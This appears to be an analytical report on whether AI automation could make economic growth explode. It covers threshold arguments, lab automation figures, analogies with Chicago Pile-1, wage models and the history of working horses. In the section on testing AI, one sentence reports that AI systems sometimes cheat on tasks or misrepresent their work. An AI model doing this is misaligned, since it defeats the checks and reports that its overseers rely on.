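Coey's point about self-improvement is stronger. Jones and Tonetti's model has one stock of ideas for the whole economy, and research grows with total output. Better AI can therefore speed up AI research only after it has raised total output, while a real AI company can immediately use a new model to help develop the next one. Coey suggests separate stocks for different kinds of ideas. Davidson and colleagues have since built a model with separate stocks for software, hardware and general research, but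 their simulations that give dates leave out the weak links. Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose number would grow with investment in AI. Jones and Tonetti's model already counts software that does a task alone as capital, but it doesn't let that capital grow faster than other capital, however profitable it becomes. Coey concedes that suggesting such extensions is far easier than building them.

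Another criticism is that, even if the model is right, robots will probably do general labour as well as people by about 2030. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as helping a confused patient with dementia through the night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal, or playing professional sport. Only the rewiring is clearly part of making machines, so the other tasks could limit consumption without slowing growth in the number of machines.

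As evidence that physical work could change slowly, Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after a famous robot-car race in 2005. But engineers built most of those systems only for driving, so the delay is weaker evidence about robots that can apply what they learn in one job to another.

### What steady growth can rule out

Recent growth has been ordinary. American GDP per person grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 2016 and 2024, according to World Bank figures that Latham-Proença cites, and productivity grew by 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. This does not necessarily count against the faster forecasts.

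Latham-Proença's formulas show why that would be a mistake. The table gives the growth they imply for each year of a takeoff that ends with full automation.

| Years since the takeoff began | Human tasks taken over | Growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 6% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 10% | 2.9 |
| 5 | 24% | 4.4 |
| 10 | 76% | 12.2 |
| 15 | 100% | 18.0 |

After two years, growth would be half a percentage point above normal. American productivity growth has changed by more than that for other reasons, as it did in the slowdown between 2007 and 2019. An economist watching official figures would have little reason to suspect a change before the third year. By the time the change was unmistakable, machines would have taken over perhaps a quarter of human work.

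Steady growth should do little to change anyone's mind about whether a takeoff has just begun. In an example with invented probabilities, you start out thinking it equally likely that a takeoff has just begun and that nothing has changed. Growth close to 2 percent has a 70 percent chance of appearing in the first case and an 80 percent chance in the second. Seeing it would lower your estimate for the takeoff from 50 to 47 percent.

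Korinek and colleagues find that the scenarios for 2030 diverge almost entirely after 2027, so earlier data would do little to show which one is coming. They note that AI's muted effect on the job market so far could mean either that the effects will stay small or that an extreme change has only just begun.

Steady growth is evidence against some forecasts. In Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation, growth would have passed 5 percent by 2026 and income would be about a sixth above its old trend. Neither has happened, so the American economy did not switch to that path in 2020. It could still switch later, which would move all the dates back. Growth data are even less useful for predicting what happens at the very end of automation. On the historical path, growth rates would look the same for 75 years whether or not people kept the last 3 percent of tasks.

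Wages could be a better signal than GDP. In the extreme scenario, pay in non-cognitive occupations rises by about half relative to pay in cognitive ones by 2030, a larger change than the 32 percent change in GDP. It is also more specific to AI, because few other causes of a productivity boom would raise electricians' pay so much relative to accountants'. But most of the change in relative pay would also come after 2027.

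### Figures from inside the AI companies

If AI research is automated first, the earliest evidence should appear in the research labs. Chan and colleagues collect the companies' disclosures. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026. OpenAI reports using AI in practically every part of the company, and Google uses it, to varying degrees, in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or generating research ideas.

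The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of f, the automated share of research tasks. It leaves out choosing what to test and deciding whether to believe the result. Code is also cheaper to produce when AI writes it, so companies may produce more of it.

Another Anthropic figure, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, comes closer. It rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Even 26 percent implies only a limited gain in speed by itself. If AI did that work instantly and for free, and sigma were 0.5, research could go at most 1.35 times as fast under the earlier formulas, or about 1.8 times if the staff moved to the remaining work.

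Work that needed closer human involvement fell from 99 to 74 percent of the total in five months. At that rate, its share would halve about every 12 months. Explosive growth with weak links requires the human-only share of tasks to halve every 10 to 14 months, depending on sigma. The share of work needing closer human involvement is the only published figure that resembles this human-only share, and it is falling at about the required rate.

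That comparison needs a lot of caution. The condition covered every sector of the economy, but this figure covers only one company's research over five months. Work done under high-level supervision still requires a supervisor. AI also presumably took over the easiest work first, so the remaining work could shrink much more slowly. Still, five more such figures, from several companies, would be better evidence of whether an explosion is approaching than five more years of GDP data.

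### Testing what AI can do

Outside organisations can't see inside the labs, so they mostly test the models. According to Chan and colleagues, the best AI systems can now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, while in 2023 they could complete only tasks that take seconds. They cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates research projects lasting months by mid-2028.

The best-known test is the time horizon published by METR, but long horizons are hard to measure. Latham-Proença reports METR's warnings that figures above 16 hours are unreliable and that the estimate depends on which tasks are in the test. One METR report is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Models also fail half the time on tasks as long as their horizon, so a company couldn't leave important work of that length to them. Transformer's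 *Against the METR graph* describes the time horizon as a measure of software engineering, which is one part of AI research and a small part of the economy. It doesn't show how soon robots could do physical work such as building a chip factory.

AI's record at doing research is mixed. Chan and colleagues report that AI has found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research, and that in some situations it predicts more accurately which research ideas will work. An automated system has produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. But AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

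Failures of this kind could be weak links that delay research even if AI wrote all the code. Chan and colleagues also warn that AI that does well on benchmarks doesn't always make people more productive at real work.

### Better measures

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures that would fill some of these gaps. They note that real research has vaguer goals and slower feedback than benchmarks do, and that some test questions leak into training data. Tests also stop being informative once models pass them, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. High scores can show that automation is getting closer, but not how far away it is.

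Several of the proposed measures match quantities in the growth models, but each could mislead.

| Measure | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Trials comparing people, AI, and both together | Whether people still add anything | Depends on which tasks and people take part |
| How researchers spend their time | Which tasks have stayed human | People may keep doing work AI could do |
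| Computing needed to reach a fixed score | How fast software improves | Part of the gain may come from larger training runs |
| Computing as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing staff | Also rises when companies train bigger models |
| Number of researchers | Whether companies need fewer people | Can rise during automation, as with the weavers |

The computing needed to reach a fixed score may be the most useful of these for forecasting a software explosion, because efficiency was the largest source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's estimates. It would help most alongside figures on how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Estimates of r depend on that split and only the companies know it, so Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report it.

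*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) lists what the two leading American labs have begun to report. Both publish figures on how productive their contributors are. OpenAI also reports the speed of experiments and how often its coding agents succeed or need help on tasks of different lengths. Neither company has said what level of any of these figures would lead it to limit automation.

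## When may a precedent be trusted below a threshold and set aside above it?

Supporters of the threshold argument rely on the record of automation up to a point and disregard it beyond that point. Lawyers and scientists also limit how far they apply a precedent, and their practice offers some standards for judging whether the supporters have good reason to do this or are choosing evidence to suit a conclusion.

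### What makes a precedent apply

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses three cases to show how legal analogies work. In 1932 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found a manufacturer liable after a customer fell ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it. The manufacturer could have foreseen such harm, and the customer had no chance to inspect the drink. A court later applied the same principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse. The principle did not cover a workman hurt by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects.

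The first ruling applied to the new case only if the reason for it also held there. Physical resemblance did not settle the question, even though a crane is much more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer is.

Older accounts of analogy came closer to counting similarities and differences. John Stuart Mill thought that every relevant similarity makes the conclusion somewhat more probable, and David Hume thought that every difference weakens it. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which is evidence that simple life might exist on Mars. This is better evidence for life on Mars 3.5 billion years ago than for life there now, even though Mars now is more like Antarctica, because Mars was warmer then and cold works against life.

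In the 1960s the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed three requirements for a scientific analogy. The two cases must share observable features, those features must be causally related to the feature being predicted, and the new case must not lack anything essential to that relation. Paul Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010) keeps the core of these requirements but allows relations other than causal ones, such as mathematical proof. On his account, a difference between the cases defeats an analogy only if it breaks the relation between the features they are known to share and the one being predicted.

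The philosopher John Norton argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that no general rule separates good analogies from bad ones, and that whether an analogy holds depends on some fact about the world. Galileo saw points of light on the moon just ahead of the advancing sunlight and concluded that the moon had mountains. His inference was correct because light and shadow work the same way there as on Earth. The moon's depressions also look like seas, but no such fact connects their appearance with water.

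One of Norton's examples shows how a precedent can be good in some conditions and bad in others. Physicists once treated heat as a fluid, because it flows from hot places to cold ones. The analogy works well for a metal bar warmed at one end, where heat moves but none disappears, but it fails for a steam engine, which turns some of the heat into work. Norton points out that a general warning about weak analogies would hardly have helped a scientist in the early nineteenth century. Scientists needed experiments to show that heat is not conserved.

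### The link between past automation and steady growth

The precedent for automation is two centuries of machines taking over part of the work, and the prediction based on it is that growth will stay near 2 percent. On the weak-link account, the precedent supports this prediction because people were essential to some task. As long as they still are, the many differences between a power loom and a language model don't matter much. Under full automation, people are by definition no longer essential to any task, so the precedent no longer supports the prediction.

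Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, objects that people often don't already know the linking fact, and the analogy is supposed to establish it. The same difficulty arises here because economists have good evidence for weak links in the past but disagree about how much else held growth back and whether people will remain essential.

Someone who trusts the record could reply that a precedent doesn't need a known mechanism. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve similarities between lightning and the electricity in his laboratory, and predicted a thirteenth, that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause connecting it to the other twelve, and he asked for an experiment to test it. Growth has likewise stayed steady through engines, electricity and computers, which is a reason to give the record some weight even if the weak-link account is wrong.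 But all of those inventions left essential work for people, so adding more of them to the list doesn't test what happens when no such work is left.

### A threshold that data from below predicted

In the autumn of 1942 a team led by the physicist Enrico Fermi built Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor, in a squash court under the stands of a sports field. The pile was a stack of graphite bricks, many of them holding lumps of uranium, and the team added one layer at a time.

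Uranium gives off a few neutrons by itself. A neutron can split a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons, but some neutrons escape from the pile and others get absorbed. Let k be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. As long as k is below 1, one starting neutron leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

When k is 0.5 the total is 2, at 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. At 1 the total grows without limit, and the reaction sustains itself. A larger pile loses a smaller fraction of its neutrons through its surface, so k rose with each added layer.

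Every night the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. The table shows readings from Fermi (1952), *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, and the growth per layer calculated from them.

| Layers | Activity of the foil | Growth per layer since the row above | Radius squared / activity |
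|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | | 390 |
| 25 | 148 | 13% | 270 |
| 36 | 470 | 11% | 149 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 14% | 52 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 30% | 9.5 |

From layer 15 to layer 47, the activity grew at a fairly steady 11 to 14 percent per layer. A prediction based only on that growth rate would have been badly wrong ten layers later.

Fermi watched the last column instead, for a reason Smyth explains in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. If the material were only just good enough to sustain a reaction in an infinitely large pile, the activity would grow with the square of the radius and the last column would stay constant. With better material, the column falls to zero as the pile approaches the critical size, just as 1 − k does, and it is much easier to see where a curve reaches zero than where one reaches infinity.

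A straight line through the first two values in that column reaches zero between layers 47 and 48. A line through the values for layers 36 and 47 reaches zero at layer 53, and one through the last two values does so between layers 55 and 56. The early estimates were too low, which made them safe, and they improved as the pile grew. Fermi put the critical point at about layer 56. By the afternoon of 1 December, according to Atomic Archive's *Computations Forecast Success*, tests showed that the pile was rapidly approaching that point. The team stopped at layer 57 and ran the reactor the next day.

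Earlier calculations were less accurate. Smyth reports that the pile reached critical size at three quarters of the height the most cautious estimates called for. A team that relied on those estimates and took no measurements during construction could have built well past the threshold without knowing it.

### Can economists do the same?

Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a likeness in which the same relations hold between different things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. Neutrons and machines have little in common, but Zeira's growth formula has the same form as the one for the pile:

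growth per person = g / (1 − capital share)

Here g is the yearly improvement in technology, and the capital share takes the place of k. As the capital share approaches 1, growth rises without limit.

An economist could therefore copy Fermi and track the labour share, which is 1 minus the capital share. In the United States it fell from 63.9 percent in early 2000 to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026. A straight line through those two points reaches zero in about 2155.

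That date means nothing, because the labour share is a bad gauge of how far automation has advanced. The physics required Fermi's column to fall at every reading, but the labour share need not fall as machines take over more tasks. Zeira's formula requires sigma, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, to be 1. If tasks are complements, the capital share need not rise toward 100 percent as automation advances. In the example by Aghion and colleagues, it levels off at about a third while the automated share of tasks keeps approaching 100 percent. In the United States, the capital share hardly changed between 1950 and 2000, although machines took over many more tasks.

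Fermi's team had also tested each arrangement of uranium and graphite in smaller piles, and found that k would be about 1.07 for the uranium metal and 1.03 to 1.04 for the oxide in an infinitely large pile. So they knew that a threshold existed before they looked for it. The last layers were also much like the earlier ones, whereas the last human tasks may be very different from those machines have already taken over. Nobody can first test a small economy that has no human workers. The two quantities that matter most, sigma and the share of tasks that only people can do, are rough estimates.

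The team could also repeat its measurement every night and stop when it liked. Any one of several strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, was enough to shut the reaction down. An economy, by contrast, approaches full automation only once, with no agreed measure of how close it is and no single person in charge of each step.

### The charge of special pleading

Critics can reasonably ask how the threshold argument differs from an excuse for failed forecasts. A forecaster in 1900 might have predicted that electricity would make growth explode. When it didn't, he could have said that electricity automated too little and that computers would do it. When computers didn't, he could have said that they also automated too little and that AI would do it. By always placing the threshold just beyond the latest data, he could keep his forecast forever.

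The problem resembles a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, which *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference* (Norton, 2014) lists among the classic problems of induction. In a simplified version, an object is "grue" if it is green until the end of 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far fits "grue" as well as it fits "green". Similarly, every year of growth since 1870 fits "2 percent until full automation and 30 percent afterwards" as well as it fits "2 percent always", so the record alone can't show which is right.

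Still, some claims of this form are true. Water heated in an open pan gets steadily hotter until it reaches about 100 degrees Celsius, then boils and stays at that temperature. Nobody calls this special pleading, because people know what changes at that point and can check the claim with a thermometer.

Some proposed thresholds do badly when checked against history. The 13 percent threshold from the four-sector model, applied to machines in general in 1950, would have predicted an explosion from about 1958, which did not happen. This counts against that particular threshold, but it also shows that such claims, unlike the imaginary forecaster's, can be specific enough to be proved wrong.

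### Four tests

Four questions help to separate a real threshold from a convenient one. The table compares the threshold argument with Chicago Pile-1.

| Test | Chicago Pile-1 | Threshold argument |
|---|---|---|
| Is there independent evidence for the mechanism? | Yes | Mostly |
| Does one model fit the record below and produce the change above? | Yes | Yes, but rival models also fit the record |
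| Did anyone state the location in advance? | Yes, about layer 56 | In principle, but nobody can measure it well |
| Could an observation count against it? | Yes, within days | Yes, but mostly after the threshold |

The critics have a point about the mechanism. Aghion and colleagues openly say that Zeira's model needs improving to fit the historical evidence, and weak links are one of the improvements, which is much what a special pleader would offer. But Baumol described the effect in 1967, long before anyone used it to explain why automation hadn't sped up growth, and separate studies of how firms swap capital for labour also point to a sigma below 1. The other part of the mechanism, that an economy can't turn its output into more workers as it can into machines, is a fact about people that nobody invented to save a forecast. Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation*,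 stress that labour is the only input of such importance with this limit.

The argument differs most from "grue" on the second test. In Growiec's model, partial automation is full automation with one extra restriction, that machines can't do the second sub-task. At the threshold this restriction stops applying, and nothing new has to start.

Erdil and Besiroglu claim more broadly that a standard model in which people produce the ideas accounts for accelerating growth when population rose with output, the end of that acceleration when population growth slowed, and long-run growth at about the rate of population growth. The last fits only loosely, because output in rich countries has grown at about 3 percent a year and their populations much more slowly. Explanations that emphasise institutions also fit parts of the record, so the model's fit doesn't show that it is right.

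In theory, the threshold is reached when no essential task needs a person, and growth changes at that point. But if machines did every task on a list of essential tasks and growth stayed at 2 percent, a supporter of this theory could always say that the list had missed one. To prevent that, supporters would have to publish the list in advance, along with how much growth should rise and how soon. Jones and Tonetti's lists of at least 100 essential tasks per industry could be a starting point, though ChatGPT compiled them.

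The argument does worst on the last test. Many years of ordinary growth with machines doing everything would refute it, but that evidence would come too late to help anyone forecast. Until then, the argument can only be tested indirectly. For example, the weak-link account would be in doubt if firms had spent a steeply rising share of their income on computers as computing got cheaper, but they did not.

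Another sign Growiec proposes is how easily people and machines can substitute for each other, which should become harder while automation is partial and easier late in the move to full automation. He cites an estimate that substitution in the United States has become harder since the 1980s, which fits partial automation but also fits the early stage of full automation in his model. Other studies find that substitution has become easier, and he sets them aside because he thinks the late stage is very unlikely to have arrived. The sign is a weak test of his theory because the theory allows for change in either direction.

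A better test of the threshold argument might come from one part of the economy. Suppose a mining company ran a mine without people, from digging to maintenance, and tried to expand it by adding machines. If output kept pace with the machines, that would support the claim that human work had been the limit. If something else soon limited output, the threshold argument would be weaker, and economists would learn this before the whole economy was automated.

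### What each side gets right

Aghion and colleagues want to test models of AI against history, which is more modest than extending the growth trend into the future. History showed that Zeira's model was wrong as it stood, and any model of full automation should have to explain the same two centuries. Aghion and colleagues also admit that economists don't know enough to say how the pace of automation will respond to research.

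Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely on precedent more heavily in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its economic effects to take decades because organisations adapt slowly. They also expect more and more people to work on controlling AI. If that control remains an essential task, people remain a weak link and the precedent still applies. Their essay is therefore best read as an argument that the economy will stay below the threshold for a long time, and is much less useful for predicting growth after the economy crosses it.

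Erdil and Besiroglu accept that past technologies are a good guide to a typical new one, so they would not expect fusion power, for example, to make growth explode. They make an exception for AI that can cheaply do most or all human work, because under most growth models such AI has a substantial chance of causing explosive growth. In Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu adds that earlier inventions automated particular jobs or tasks, which standard theory predicts would not change the growth rate. On this view, economists should have expected steady growth after electricity and computers. If the theory is right, this is a good answer to the story about the forecaster in 1900.

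They also see that the threshold argument weakens their own case, because predicting an explosion means using growth models outside the conditions in which anyone has seen them work. If the end of human work can make a 150-year trend useless, it can do the same to estimates of sigma and the returns to research, which come from the same period. The argument should therefore make people less confident both that the trend will continue and that growth will explode.

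History still offers some help above the threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu note that growth rates rose about thirtyfold from the age of farming until a new bottleneck appeared, when population stopped rising with output. In logarithmic terms that is one bottleneck in 1.5 tenfold increases. They use a standard rule for estimating the chance of a repeat:

chance of a new bottleneck before growth rises another tenfold = 1 − 1 / (1 + 1/1.5) = 40%

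One past event is a weak basis for estimating a probability, and they think the true figure is substantially lower because land and energy leave a lot of room. But the calculation shows that a forecaster who sets aside the last two centuries can still learn from the longer record.

### Weighting the regimes

Nobody knows whether machines will eventually do everything, so a forecaster doesn't have to choose between trusting the precedent and ignoring it. She can estimate how likely each course of automation is, forecast growth separately for each, and add up the results:

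chance of explosive growth = sum of (chance of each course × chance of explosive growth on that course)

Partial automation has to be split into slow and very fast cases, because the very fast case could also produce a boom. The precedent comes from slow partial automation and closely resembles only that case. In the example below, explosive growth means that world output grows by 30 percent in at least one year this century. The 50 percent chance of explosive growth under full automation is Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate, and all the other inputs are invented.

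| Course of automation this century | Chance of this course | Chance of explosive growth on it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial, at about the historical pace | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Partial, but much faster | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Full | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Total | 100% | | 20.5% |

Someone who relied only on the precedent would say 1 percent, and someone who assumed full automation would say 50 percent. A sceptic who kept the same figures in the third column but gave the three courses chances of 80, 15 and 5 percent would get about 7 percent. The sceptic and the first forecaster disagree only about how likely each kind of automation is, not about what it would do.

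Averaging the growth rates themselves would be a mistake. A 20 percent chance of 30 percent annual growth and an 80 percent chance of 2 percent annual growth average to 7.6 percent, which matches neither case. A pension fund that planned for 7.6 percent would probably run short of money. It would do better to plan for ordinary growth and consider separately what it would do in a boom.

New evidence should change the weights. If robots learned to do most building work, the forecaster might move 20 points from the first row to the last, which would raise the total to about 30 percent. Another year of 2 percent growth would change the total very little, because growth would look much the same early in a takeoff.

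The third column may also have to change. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the obstacles to explosive growth tend to be overcome together or not at all, because AI that can get around one of them can probably get around others. If the news about robots also raised the forecaster's estimate for full automation from 50 to 60 percent, the total would be about 35 percent.

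## Which lessons of past automation survive full automation?

Besides steady growth, people draw four lessons from past automation: machines raised average wages, ideas got harder to find, firms took decades to adopt new technologies, and having plenty of one kind of work rarely made up for a shortage of another. We can expect each lesson to hold under full automation only if the reason behind it still applies. Only some of these reasons require people to be essential.

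### Wages

The lesson about wages depends most on people still being needed for some work. On the weak-link account, machines raised pay by making machine work plentiful, which left human work scarce by comparison. If no task needs a person, human work can't become scarce in this way. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows that wages could collapse even before machines can do every task.

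In their model, sigma is 0.5, and one unit of capital does the same work on an automated task as one worker. Labour stays scarce as long as

capital per worker > f / (1 − f)

where f is the share of all tasks that machines can do. If f is too high for that, there are too few machines to fill all the tasks open to them. Displaced workers then do some of those tasks themselves, and a worker earns only as much as a unit of capital. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and investment.

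The table shows wages calculated from Korinek and Suh's equations. At the start, machines do 61 percent of tasks, each worker has 4.6 units of capital, and the wage is 100.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Same capital | Twice the capital | Ten times the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 146 | 209 |
| 70% | 83 | 156 | 317 |
| 82% | 36 | 104 | 522 |
| 90% | 36 | 37 | 468 |
| 100% | 36 | 36 | 36 |

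Without new investment, more automation lowers wages immediately. With ten times the capital, wages rise fivefold as automation increases, then fall. At full automation, extra capital no longer raises wages, and workers earn what they would in an economy with no machines.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, wages rise roughly in line with output, at about 2 percent a year. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, machines quickly take over a large block of tasks, but the harder ones take much longer. Wages also collapse in this case, but by about year nine investment has caught up, labour is scarce again, and wages start to rise.

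If the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, faster automation helps workers only up to a point. In Korinek and Suh's calculations, long-run wage growth peaks at 18 percent a year, when machines take over 9 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. If machines take over 15 percent a year, wages grow by only 6 percent, and if they take over more than 18 percent, wages collapse. Jones and Tonetti put the historical rate of automation at 1.7 percent a year. If automation outpaced investment, the lesson about wages could therefore stop holding even while people are still essential.

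Trammell and Korinek consider the early rise in wages robust, but not the size of the collapse. We can't tell from data on a partly automated economy how productive people would be once machines competed with them on every task, so the same history fits many different final wages. Korinek and Suh's main model also holds all other technology constant. If that technology kept improving, a wage that had fallen from 100 to 36 would recover in about eleven years at 10 percent annual growth, or a century at 1 percent.

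### What a worker would be worth

Restrepo finds that once machines do all the essential work, nobody can earn more than the computing needed to replace them would cost. If $40,000 of computing a year could do an accountant's job, no firm would pay an accountant more than that. But Restrepo also finds that total wages would never fall below their level before AI, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to.

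This guarantee holds only if computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Workers in the zone would also need land, buildings and equipment, and they would have to outbid firms that run on AI to get them. The workers in Korinek and Suh's model do so badly because they end up with no more than they could produce with their labor alone. Restrepo expects the damage to be limited, partly because AI would also expand the supply of energy and usable land.

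Trammell and Korinek compare capable robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same skills as the existing workforce, wages return to their old level once firms have built enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, existing workers as a group gain from trading with them. So if machines are even slightly imperfect substitutes for people, wages rise as machines multiply. Wages are less likely to rise if land is scarce. In their formula for the case where only machines improve, wages still rise if land earns 5 percent of income and the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is below 20, but the elasticity has to be below 5 if land earns 20 percent.

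Wages can fall when better robots draw investment away from the equipment workers use. Suppose a haulage firm can buy either trucks for human drivers or robots. As robots improve, it buys fewer trucks, and each driver has less to work with. If a third of the income in the part of the economy that employs people goes to the owners of equipment, and robots improve by 10 percent a year, wages fall unless the technology that people use improves by at least 5 percent a year. Full automation removes the main reason to expect wages to rise, but they won't necessarily fall.

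### Working horses

The economist Wassily Leontief warned that workers could be replaced as horses were, which stayed in use through successive waves of new technology until engines took over their work. *learning more from horse employment history*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how horses kept working after canals and railways were built. A horse could pull fifty times as much along a canal as on a road, but cheaper transport increased the amount of goods moved so much that demand for horses held up. Railways cut the daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 to one within about three years. But people and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

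The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, and then fell to three million by 1960 (Brynjolfsson and McAfee, *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, 2015). Railways took over one of the horse's tasks, and cars, trucks and tractors later took over nearly all of them.

Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Horses had one too. The essay's example is a horse that can plough one acre or haul 5 ton-miles a day, and a tractor that can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing, because each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. But if hauling those 10 ton-miles earns less than the horse costs to keep for a day, the farmer is better off without the horse. In the same way, people could have a comparative advantage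 in some task and still not earn a living from it.

Keeping horses also took a lot of land. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode 2001) estimates that between 1880 and 1920 American work animals ate the output of about 27 percent of harvested cropland. Feed got cheaper as tractors spread, and the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but horses were still replaced.

The economist Brian Albrecht objects in *You are not a horse* that the comparison between people and horses depends entirely on the assumption that AI will become a perfect substitute for people. The LessWrong essay acknowledges that much of a horse's upkeep was shelter and the farmer's time, which tractors didn't make cheaper. AI could lower the cost of nearly everything people need, so wages would have to fall further before people couldn't live on them. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people want some services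 from other people, and that people can vote, revolt and own machines. But owning machines helps only those who have wealth, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of a society generally owns little more than 5 percent of its wealth.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Forecasts of faster growth rely on the past as well. Nobody has measured the returns to research, r, in an economy where machines do the research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues assume that r stays the same when AI takes over from human researchers, and Restrepo applies the usual equation for human research to machines. In Restrepo's model,

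growth of output = growth of computing × (1 + r)

If computing grows by 30 percent a year, output grows by about 40 percent when r is 0.32 and by 60 percent when r is 1.

Some factors that determine r, such as a shortage of good ideas or experiments that take years, don't depend on who does the research. But the fall in researchers' average ability would end if every researcher were a copy of the best AI. Correcting for this fall raises the estimate of r to 0.6, which means that doubling technology takes about three times as much cumulative research, rather than almost nine times as much.

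The gains from working in parallel could also differ if a lab puts its computing into one connected system. Trammell and Korinek suggest that estimates based on separate human brains could mislead, just as we would misjudge the benefits of a larger population if we imagined that everyone had to live on a separate farm, without labs or cities. But a million copies of one AI might have similar ideas and duplicate more work than a million different people would.

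The general lesson survives, since ideas can run short whether people or machines are looking for them. The value of r is less certain to carry over, because it could be higher or lower for machines.

### Delays in adoption

Electrification is the standard example of slow adoption. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that it took decades because owners had to rebuild their factories. A steam engine drove all the machines in a building through shafts and belts. Much of the benefit of electricity came only when each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the work.

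Tractors spread slowly too. In 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, and only 5 percent had a tractor and no work animals. The delay was partly because early tractors were huge and couldn't work between rows of growing crops. The first general-purpose model that could do so appeared in 1924.

AI's effects have also been slow to reach the wider economy. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, call them disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. They blame slow adoption, the need to reorganise work, and a "J-curve", in which productivity often dips after a new technology arrives and rises only later. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, cites a 2025 study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found rapid adoption of chatbots but little effect on earnings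 or recorded hours.

Adoption can be much faster where little needs rebuilding. Anthropic switched quickly to AI-written code, which required no new buildings, but an AI company's staff also know the technology unusually well.

Full automation would remove some causes of delay. A firm without employees has nobody to retrain and no jobs to redesign, and it could copy a system that works in one branch to all the others. New, fully automated firms could also compete with old ones that were slow to change. But people would still make the decisions until full automation arrived, so the human causes of delay could postpone it.

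Other causes of delay would remain. Power stations and factories take time to build, although robots might shorten that time. Lawmakers and courts would still determine how long permits and liability rules take. Computing power could also be scarce. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the chips of early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual workers. The world has about 3.5 billion human workers. Even if the stock of chips kept doubling every ten months, it would take about seven years before chips could run as many virtual workers as there are human ones.

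Restrepo shows that how suddenly wages change depends on what delays automation. If computing is scarce, firms automate a task only when it justifies the computing it uses, and wages adjust gradually. If computing is plentiful and only the methods for automating tasks are missing, firms adopt each new method at once, and pay in the affected jobs can drop suddenly.

### Substitution between tasks

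Economists measure two kinds of substitution, and full automation would affect them differently. One is between capital and labour, and Albrecht notes in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most estimates put its elasticity well below 1. When societies accumulated capital in the past, returns on it therefore fell fast enough to stop capital's share of income from rising sharply. Growiec (2023), in *Industry 4.0?*, cites a similar result for American research.

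In Growiec's framework, the elasticity of substitution between human thinking and software depends on how far automation can go. It is below 1 if people must always do some of the essential thinking, and above 1 if machines can do all of it. So we could learn little about full automation from even a perfect estimate of the elasticity made under partial automation.

The other kind of substitution is between tasks, and sigma measures it. More diagnosis doesn't make up for a lack of nursing, whether people or machines do the work. In Korinek and Suh's model, sigma stays at 0.5 even when full automation makes people and machines interchangeable. Sigma would then no longer protect wages, but it would still determine how much one slow task, such as a long experiment, held back everything else.

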